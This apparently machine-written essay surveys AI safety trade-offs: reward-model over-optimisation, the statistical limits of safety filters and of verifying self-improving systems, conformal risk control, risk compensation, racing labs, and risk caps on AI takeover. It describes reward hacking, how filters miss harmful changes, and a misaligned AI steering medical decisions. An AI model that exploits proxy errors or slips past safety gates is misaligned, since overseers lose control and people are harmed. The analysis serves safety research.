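In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made an early measurement of reward over-optimisation, using an artificial "real" reward so that they could see when a proxy for it went wrong. They trained a simpler reward model as the proxy and optimised a policy against it. According to Cohen and colleagues, the real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve as optimisation increased, and eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between errors and quality probably caused the fall, since the open reward models they examined had light tails.

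Best-of-N sampling is a simple example of the same effect. The system draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. No response becomes more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so the average error of the reward model on the chosen response is at most √N × ε. Drawing more samples makes the system more likely to find a good response, but also more likely to find one that the reward model overrates.

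Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret with one term for each effect. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C/N + √N × ε.

With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the limit first falls and then rises.

| Samples (N) | Too few good candidates | Errors in the reward model | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
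| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper also proves that, in some cases, best-of-N has regret that shrinks only like ε^(2/3), even with the best choice of N. The lower bound for all algorithms shrinks like ε.

Their own algorithm closes this gap by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. Always giving the strange response from the first example incurs a penalty of about 9 under KL and about 5,000 under χ². The best policy under the χ² penalty multiplies the base probability of each response by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.05, the strange response gets a probability of 0.11%, compared with 69% under the KL penalty.

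The algorithm approximates this policy by drawing responses and accepting each one with a probability proportional to its multiplier. With a suitable β, its regret is at most a constant times √C × ε, which matches the lower bound apart from the constant. Drawing more samples never weakens the guarantee, because β, not N, controls how cautious the algorithm is. However, choosing the ideal β requires knowing C and ε, so a developer usually has to tune it by experiment.

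Huang and colleagues tested both methods on small language models. The changes in accuracy below are percentages of the base policy's accuracy, with Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and 8,192 samples per question.

| Questions | Reward model | Best-of-N | Huang and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |
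| Harder mathematics (MATH) | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 responses to school mathematics questions gave worse answers than taking one at random. The new method avoided this loss but gained almost nothing. A better reward model made much more difference than a better algorithm, and many of the differences between algorithms weren't statistically significant. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it used the best value of its parameter β while N, the number of responses, stayed fixed. Huang and colleagues expect larger differences on tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong.

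### More data or less optimisation

Over-optimisation requires both a mistake in the proxy and an optimiser strong enough to find it. A developer with a perfect proxy could optimise as hard as possible and lose nothing, but the lower bound of Huang and colleagues applies to every algorithm that uses a flawed proxy, however gently it optimises. The slope of the frontier therefore comes from missing data, and the method of optimisation mainly determines how far below the frontier the system ends up.

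Optimising less therefore sometimes sacrifices nothing of value. Taking the best of 8,192 responses with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy, so drawing fewer samples would have sacrificed nothing. There is a trade-off when an unusual response might be excellent or terrible and the data don't show which. A quantilizer or a χ² penalty then avoids most of the possible harm by giving up most of the possible benefit.

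The missing data can be easy to collect. In the first example, one correct rating of the strange response would settle its value. Developers can collect ratings for the responses that the optimised model actually gives, retrain the reward model and repeat. This works best when correcting one mistake also corrects many similar ones. If each mistake has to be corrected separately, further optimisation leads to the next one. The method also requires people who can judge the responses, and they have to judge an irreversible action before anyone takes it.

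Stronger optimisation also requires better data. To keep √N × ε constant while drawing 100 times as many samples, a developer has to reduce the reward model's average squared error by a factor of 100. A reward model good enough for choosing among ten responses may therefore be unreliable for choosing among a million.

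## What a safety filter misses and what it wrongly blocks

A developer can also use a learned score as a filter, to reject bad cases rather than search for the best one. The filter might check a model's answers, an agent's proposed actions or changes to the system itself. It can err by accepting a harmful case or blocking a good one. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it accepts.

When harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter blocks many more good requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 10% of good ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 harmful ones, misses 100, and blocks 99,900 good ones, or 111 good requests for every harmful one blocked.

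### The best filter for the evidence

Suppose a filter sees only the wording of a request, which falls into one of four groups.

| Wording | Share of good requests | Share of harmful requests | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly harmless | 70% | 1% | 70 |
| Slightly odd | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Suspicious | 8% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Plainly harmful | 2% | 60% | 0.03 |

If the filter accepts only the first group, it accepts 70% of good requests and has a miss rate of 1%. Accepting the first two groups raises these figures to 90% and 10%, and accepting the first three raises them to 98% and 40%. These points and the random mixtures between them form the ROC curve, which links the two kinds of mistake. The toy assistant's frontier was one straight piece of such a curve because all 50 unclear requests looked alike.

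No filter with the same evidence can get above this curve, as Neyman and Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Suppose another filter also has a miss rate of 10% but accepts a different mix of requests. It must block some requests from the first two groups and accept some from the other two. For each percentage point of harmful requests it blocks in the first two groups, it also blocks at least 2.2 points of good requests. For each point of harmful requests it then accepts from the other two, it accepts at most 0.27 points of good requests. So it accepts fewer good requests overall. The best rule is to accept cases in order of their likelihood ratio (the last column of the table) until the miss rate reaches its limit.

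The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to neural networks, human reviewers and committees of filters, provided they all see the same evidence. Real filters usually fall below the optimal curve because they have to learn the likelihood ratios from examples. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful prompts and responses faces serious computational barriers.

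The lemma doesn't determine which point on the curve to use. Neyman and Pearson mention an old question about how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment and on how dangerous released criminals are, so Neyman and Pearson leave the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator.

Better evidence raises the whole curve. Suppose a filter's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmful cases and on Δ for good ones. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. At a miss rate of δ, the best filter accepts a share

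Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

of good cases. At a miss rate of 1%, this is 9% if Δ is 1, 75% if Δ is 3 and 99.6% if Δ is 5.

Adding checks raises Δ only if they bring new evidence. Nine independent checks with a Δ of 1 each have a combined Δ of 3, because Δ grows with the square root of the number of independent checks. Nine checks that always make the same mistakes still have a combined Δ of 1.

### Errors over many decisions

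A filter's misses add up over many decisions, just as an agent's small chances of disaster do. To keep the total risk limited forever, the filter has to become stricter over time, which makes it block more good cases.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, an unreviewed single-author preprint, studies this problem for a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. At step n, a filter accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability aₙ. Scrivens wants it to meet two conditions:

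δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

If the first total is finite and every δₙ is below 1, the system has a nonzero chance of never accepting an unsafe change, however long it runs. The second condition rules out a filter that stays safe by eventually rejecting almost every change.

To show that the conditions conflict, Scrivens starts with a single step. Let R be the likelihood ratio of the evidence about a change. The probability of accepting a safe change is then an average over unsafe changes, in which each one counts as R if the filter accepts it and as 0 otherwise. Hölder's inequality limits this average. For any k above 1,

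a ≤ C × δ^(1 − 1/k),

where C is the kth root of the average of R^k over unsafe changes. C depends on how well the evidence separates safe changes from unsafe ones, but not on the filter. For bell curves with a Δ of 1 and k = 3, C is about 2.7.

Suppose δₙ is at most c/n^p with p above 1, so the sum of the miss rates is finite. If C is finite for some k above p/(p − 1), then aₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(p(1 − 1/k)). That exponent is also above 1, so the sum of the aₙ is finite too. For example, if δₙ is 0.1/n², the miss rates add up to 0.16. With the C above, aₙ is at most 0.59/n^(4/3). These limits add up to 2.1, so on average the filter accepts at most about two safe changes, however long the system runs.

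The argument fails for some risk schedules that fall more slowly. If δₙ is 1/(n(ln n)²) from the third step on, the total risk is still finite, but the limits on aₙ add up to infinity. Scrivens concedes that the best filter may meet both conditions in that case. It does for bell curves whenever Δ is above zero, because aₙ/δₙ grows faster than any power of ln n. So the theorem doesn't show that filters in general can't meet both conditions.

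Scrivens also derives a ceiling that applies to every schedule over a fixed number of steps. Suppose the miss rates over N steps add up to B. Each increase in the miss rate at a given step gains fewer safe changes than the one before, so the best plan is to spread the risk evenly, with a miss rate of B/N at every step. For bell curves, the values of aₙ then add up to

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

With a million steps, B = 1 and Δ = 1, this comes to about 87 accepted improvements. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a method based on formal verification. But the result depends heavily on Δ.

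| Separation (Δ) | Ceiling for a million steps and B = 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 5 | 597,000 |

These totals assume that every proposed change is safe, while B = 1 is the expected number of unsafe changes accepted if every proposal is unsafe. If half the proposals are safe, a filter with Δ = 1 accepts on average at most about 44 safe changes and 0.5 unsafe ones. The chance of accepting at least one unsafe change is then 39%.

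The first row comes from measurements in the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). For three simulated robots, Scrivens found separations between 0.059 and 0.091, which would make a filter almost useless. But these filters judged each change by looking only at the controller's parameters, without running the controller. When Scrivens gave three existing safety methods access to the full safety simulation, two accepted no unsafe changes. Running the simulation takes much more computation but provides far better evidence.

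Scrivens also reports that all eighteen learned filters in one set of experiments failed the two conditions. This is less informative than it sounds, because any filter with a constant miss rate above zero automatically fails the first condition. In a test with artificial data and a Δ of 2, the best filter accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and failed for this reason.

### Formal verification as an escape

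Scrivens instead proposes accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety. For example, suppose a controller steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Suppose also that in a fixed list of scenarios the robot always stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and that changing the controller's parameters by a distance s shifts the robot's path by at most L × s. Then any new version whose parameters are within m/L of the original's is safe in those scenarios, and the verifier only has to measure the distance between the two sets of parameters.

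The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover other scenarios, and it needs a valid L. In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the permitted distance was 0.0073. Scrivens estimated this L by testing random changes and multiplying the largest result by 2.5. For the largest controller, with 17,408 parameters, the permitted distance was only 0.00003 with a provable L, less than 1/700 of the distance with an estimated L.

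The permitted changes are therefore tiny. The learned filters were tested on random changes with a typical size of about 0.155, over 20 times the permitted distance, and the verifier would have accepted almost none of them. Scrivens instead tested the verifier on 500 changes about 30 times smaller, and it accepted them all. The figure of 500,000 likewise assumes changes small enough for half of them to pass. Even so, that figure is lower than the ceiling for a filter with a Δ of 5.

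A count of accepted changes doesn't measure improvement, either. A system that proposed the same negligible change forever would meet the second condition without getting any better. When Scrivens chose changes meant to improve performance, the verifier accepted all 200, but performance rose by only 2.95%.

The system can move beyond the permitted region by repeating the full safety check near its edge and starting a new region there. With ten regions, performance in the obstacle task rose by 10.4%, but the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 in the run that Scrivens shows in detail. In a similar experiment with a robot arm, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, presumably because the estimated L was too low.

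Scrivens also tried the method while fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The model passed every full safety check when the check used 10 prompts, but with 50 prompts it failed 20 of 49 checks and still counted as unsafe at the end. Proving that a model stays close to one that passed a check therefore gives little assurance if the check itself is unreliable.

The verifier is also an accept-or-reject rule, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to it. It can accept safe changes without any misses because its region contains no unsafe ones. The impossibility theorem rules out such a region by assuming that unsafe changes can produce any evidence that safe changes can. A learned filter given m and L could use the same rule and do equally well. The verifier therefore avoids the impossibility result by using extra information about the system. Scrivens describes computing a provable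 L for large language models as the main open problem.

### Setting a threshold from data

Without a proof, a developer has to choose the filter's threshold from examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed a method for this that works whatever model produces the scores. The developer collects n calibration cases with known outcomes. The harm in each case lies between 0 and some maximum M, and a stricter threshold must never increase it. The developer then picks the loosest threshold for which

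(total harm in the calibration cases + M) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected harm in the next case is then at most α.

The extra M stands for the next case, whose outcome is still unknown. If the developer knew the outcome, they could use any threshold that kept the average harm over all n + 1 cases at or below α. Assuming the worst about the next case makes the chosen threshold at least as strict as it would be if the outcome were known. If the cases come in random order, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected harm is no higher than their average.

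Suppose each harm counts as 1 and the limit is 1%. With 999 calibration cases, the threshold can let through at most 9 harms, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 cases even if none of them shows any harm, because (0 + 1)/10,000 is already 1 in 10,000. With fewer cases, the method uses the strictest threshold, which may block everything.

The rule of three would require about 30,000 harmless cases for the same limit, but it gives 95% confidence about one particular filter. Conformal risk control guarantees only an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a model that marks polyps in medical images, limiting the average share of polyp pixels missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points,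 so it must have exceeded 10% in many of them.

The guarantee also limits only the average harm rate over all cases. A limit of 1% allows a harm rate of 10% for one kind of request if that kind makes up a tenth of all requests and the others cause no harm. *ReCIRC* (2026) describes a method meant to control the risk for particular inputs, but its guarantee for them is only approximate and depends on good risk estimates.

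A stricter threshold can cause more harm, for example when a medical assistant refuses to give urgent advice. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected harm can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers guarantees for such cases, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses the same problem for an agent's choice of actions. These guarantees can be much looser. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with m possible thresholds and n cases, the expected harm can exceed the limit by an amount of order √(ln m / n). Ignoring constants, this is about 2 percentage points for 100 thresholds and 10,000 cases, or more than 200 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

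Like the rule of three, the method assumes that cases in use come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case is in use, weighting the calibration cases accordingly can restore the guarantee. Without this weighting, if the probability of any event differs by at most 0.01 between the two sources, the expected harm can rise by up to 0.01 × M. When M is 1, that increase is small compared with a limit of 10%, but it is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

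## Choosing how much risk to accept

A developer who knows the whole capability-risk frontier still has to choose a point on it. The right choice depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and who would gain from the extra capability.

### A cap or a price

The two standard ways to choose how much risk to accept are a cap and a penalty. Under a cap, the developer maximises capability without exceeding a set level of risk. Under a penalty, the developer subtracts K points of capability for each unit of risk and maximises what is left. If risk is the probability of a catastrophe, K is the number of points subtracted when a catastrophe is certain.

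Suppose the frontier is capability = 10√r, where r is the probability of a catastrophe. Under a price, the developer maximises

10√r − Kr.

At the best point, the slope of the frontier, 5/√r, equals K, so r = 25/K². If K is 100, the developer accepts a risk of 0.25% and gets a capability of 0.5.

A cap of 0.25% would lead to the same point. On a smooth frontier like this one, every cap corresponds to a value of K, so the choice between setting a cap and setting K matters only if the frontier moves or the developer has misjudged it. The chosen risk is sensitive to K: halving K to 50 raises the risk to 1%, while doubling it to 200 lowers the risk to about 0.06%.

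On a straight frontier like the toy assistant's, a small change in the weight the developer gives to risk can move them from one end to the other. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who decides how much patient information to show an AI that may be misaligned. Suppose 25% of patients need a treatment, and treating a patient scores 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and scores 0. With full information, an aligned AI could pick out the right patients and score 0.25 per patient, while a misaligned one could get the same number of patients treated who don't need it and score −0.25. The frontier between these options is straight, so the designer shows the AI everything if they give the worst case a weight of 49%, and nothing if they give it 51%. A cap on the worst-case loss allows a compromise. With a cap of 0.01, the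 designer can let the AI influence the treatment of 1% of patients.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh gains against losses in a similar way. They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI only if its goals are almost perfectly aligned with the person's. For a particular kind of decision, better judgement can make up for worse goals, as when people use a financial adviser whose fees they dislike. The calculation must also include the new situations that a more capable AI may get into.

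### When a safety improvement raises risk

If a better algorithm halves the risk at every level of capability, the frontier becomes 10√(2r). The best r is then 50/K², or 0.5% at K = 100. The developer now accepts twice as much risk as before, because each additional point of capability adds less risk than it used to. Other ways of choosing r give different results.

| How the developer chooses | Risk before | Risk after | Capability before | Capability after |
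| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed capability of 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cap of 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Price of K = 100 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The shape of the frontier matters just as much. Suppose capability is 200r up to a ceiling of 0.5, beyond which more risk adds nothing. At K = 100, the developer chooses to reach the ceiling, at a risk of 0.25%. After the improvement, capability rises twice as fast and reaches the ceiling at 0.125%, so the chosen risk halves. The risk falls only if K is low enough that the ceiling was already worth reaching before the improvement. At K = 300, the developer would take no risk before the improvement and 0.125% after it.

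When the frontier is smooth and gets flatter as risk rises, halving the risk at every capability level raises the chosen risk if the old frontier's slope at twice the originally chosen risk is more than half its slope at the original choice. The square-root frontier is 71% as steep at twice the risk, so the chosen risk rises. If twice the original risk lies beyond a ceiling, the slope there is zero, so the chosen risk falls.

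Whether better algorithms lower the actual risk therefore depends on the shape of the frontier and on who chooses the operating point. The improvement to the square-root frontier is good by the developer's measure, since capability minus weighted risk rises from 0.25 to 0.5. But suppose other people would suffer most of the harm, and a weight that counted their losses would be 300. With that weight, capability minus weighted risk falls from −0.25 to −0.5.

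Economists call this response risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses it for a single AI lab that values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where C is the capability it chooses and k is the value of life without AI. Suppose the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work others have done. The lab does best with C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is below k. If k is 1, the results are as follows.

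| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

More safety work makes survival less likely in this case, because a cautious lab then builds something it would otherwise have left alone. The post compares this with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

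The result depends on capability having no upper limit. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines would have gained little by flying more recklessly. The post predicts that when capability has an upper limit, safety work will typically raise the risk at first and lower it later. It doesn't estimate how large the effect is for AI.

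### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to turn safety improvements into capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of companies that compete to build a risky technology. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. In rare cases the total risk even rises, but this requires restrictive assumptions, and the group thinks it is highly unlikely in practice.

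The model also has a version of the ceiling, which companies reach when more performance is prohibitively expensive. They then can't use a safety improvement to increase performance, so the improvement always reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this limit already. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at these companies, while more careful companies may respond by taking on more dangerous projects.

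*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how strongly competition could push labs to go faster. In the model, three identical labs each choose how much computing power to put into capability research, over the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

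A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the whole period) by at least

N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs and d is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab minds waiting. κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. With three labs, d = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the minimum would be 0.25 points, because no lab could gain a lead and whoever set the rule would count all the harm.

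In the model, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. These figures aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that the labs would choose to race at that speed.

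In this model, safety improvements still reduce risk. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk at the old speed falls from 75% to 63%, but the labs respond by speeding up, which raises it to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. A developer facing the square-root frontier would cancel more than all of it, so whether safety improvements reduce risk depends on which model is closer to reality.

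The number of competitors also affects how much risk labs accept. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another 2026 model, in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the market. Gan gets a similar result if the total danger at a given speed stays fixed as labs are added. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

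A lab's position in the race also affects its choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race between states, with a more conditional result. A state that is behind cuts corners if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. In that case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up. If its hostility is moderate or the gap is large, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

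One careful lab can achieve only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

### Getting developers to pay for safety

One argument in AI safety is that every design will let developers trade some safety for capability. More testing before release takes staff and computing power away from building the next system. An agent that needs human approval for its plans works more slowly, and one without internet access or money can do less. On this argument, a safety proposal should be judged by its alignment tax, the extra time and money a safe system needs to match an unsafe one, and not rejected just because it involves a trade-off.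 The tax is infinite if no amount of time or money would be enough, which is especially bad if the safe system is also too weak to help with safety research.

The argument rests on examples, so it doesn't prove that every design has a setting that trades capability for lower risk. Some testing also improves capability by showing developers what doesn't work. But a developer who has done all the testing that improves capability enough to justify the effort faces a trade-off if more testing would still reduce risk.

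One reply is that enforcement matters more than a low tax. Competing developers will be tempted to choose the dangerous setting, so a useful dial needs a setting that outsiders can check and a law can require. But no enforcement is perfect, and people evade an 80% tax more often than a 0.1% tax.

Suppose a safety measure costs 20 million dollars and the fine for skipping it is 100 million. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the measure costs 2 million, the chance only has to be above 2%. A cheaper measure therefore needs less inspection, but with no inspection, this developer wouldn't buy even the cheap one.

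The tax may also change as systems become more capable, as *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes. Some safety problems need a large investment once and little afterwards, while others need a constant share of resources forever. For example, safety might take 5% of a developer's resources for today's systems, 60% for a narrow range of more capable ones, and 10% beyond that. A developer willing to commit 30% could meet the requirement before and after the peak but not during it. An agreement between developers would matter most at the peak, and a sudden peak would leave them little time to negotiate one. The tax at each level of capability also depends on how much risk people accept, since a stricter standard requires more resources.

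All of this assumes that developers choose the safety measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this holds for a developer that takes the dangers seriously but has to hurry because of a less careful rival. It can also hold for a less concerned developer that agrees to give up a fixed amount of usefulness for safety and lets well-informed employees decide how. In these cases, a safety technique that sacrifices less usefulness leads to more safety. Greater capability can also lead to more safety, because a developer with a comfortable lead has less to gain from going even faster.

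A developer trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff chooses whatever reassures them most cheaply, which may do little to reduce risk. Redwood Research suggests that people who want safety should then push for specific measures that are politically feasible and easy to check, even if other measures would reduce risk more cheaply.

Redwood Research also doubts that a cap on total risk would work. In principle, a cap on the yearly probability of AI takeover would lead developers to find the most efficient ways to stay below it. But Redwood expects the actual risk from AI companies to be around 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would consider insane if they believed it. A company that meets the cap has therefore probably underestimated its risk. If its estimate is a tenth of the true figure, a 1% cap allows an actual risk of 10%.

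### A risk ceiling with a deadline

The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1% per month, with outside assessors judging the risk. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

Regulators may also promise that safety measures won't delay development long enough for a rival to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government can keep both promises. The main scenario limits risk to about 1.6% per month for each of three companies, and no stage of development may come more than 12 months late. Development at full speed takes 18 months, so the companies have 30 months.

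Without any safety research, the danger from just operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of how productive that research is. The total is about 17 months, which is within the 30 months available. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

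Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. The lab spends a year only on safety research and then follows the full-speed development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the lab can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%. Customers get no service for the whole 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

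Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense. Gan fits the central estimate to a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a system of safety checks would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If safety research is less productive than estimated, the result is a longer delay under a fixed ceiling on risk, or more risk under a fixed schedule. A regulator who promises both a ceiling and a schedule therefore needs good evidence that productivity is above the minimum.

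### What developers chose in 2026

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it commits them to internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits that led every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share, a common rule on research would lower the chance to about 4%.

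Anthropic went further on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treated the speed of research as a separate question from whether a particular model is safe to release. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, giving it six more weeks for safety and security work, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said no particular safety problem had caused them.

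In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced these steps, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, they have to decide how to build AI as well as whether to build it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. He also objects that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic pushes other companies to race too.

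A delay like this can be worthwhile for society but not for a company's owners. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs 2 billion dollars and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than 2 trillion dollars. Anthropic's stock market value was about 1.3 trillion dollars at the end of November, so owners who counted only their own losses would expect the delay to save them 1.3 billion dollars and would reject it. Other people's losses could easily be large enough to justify it.
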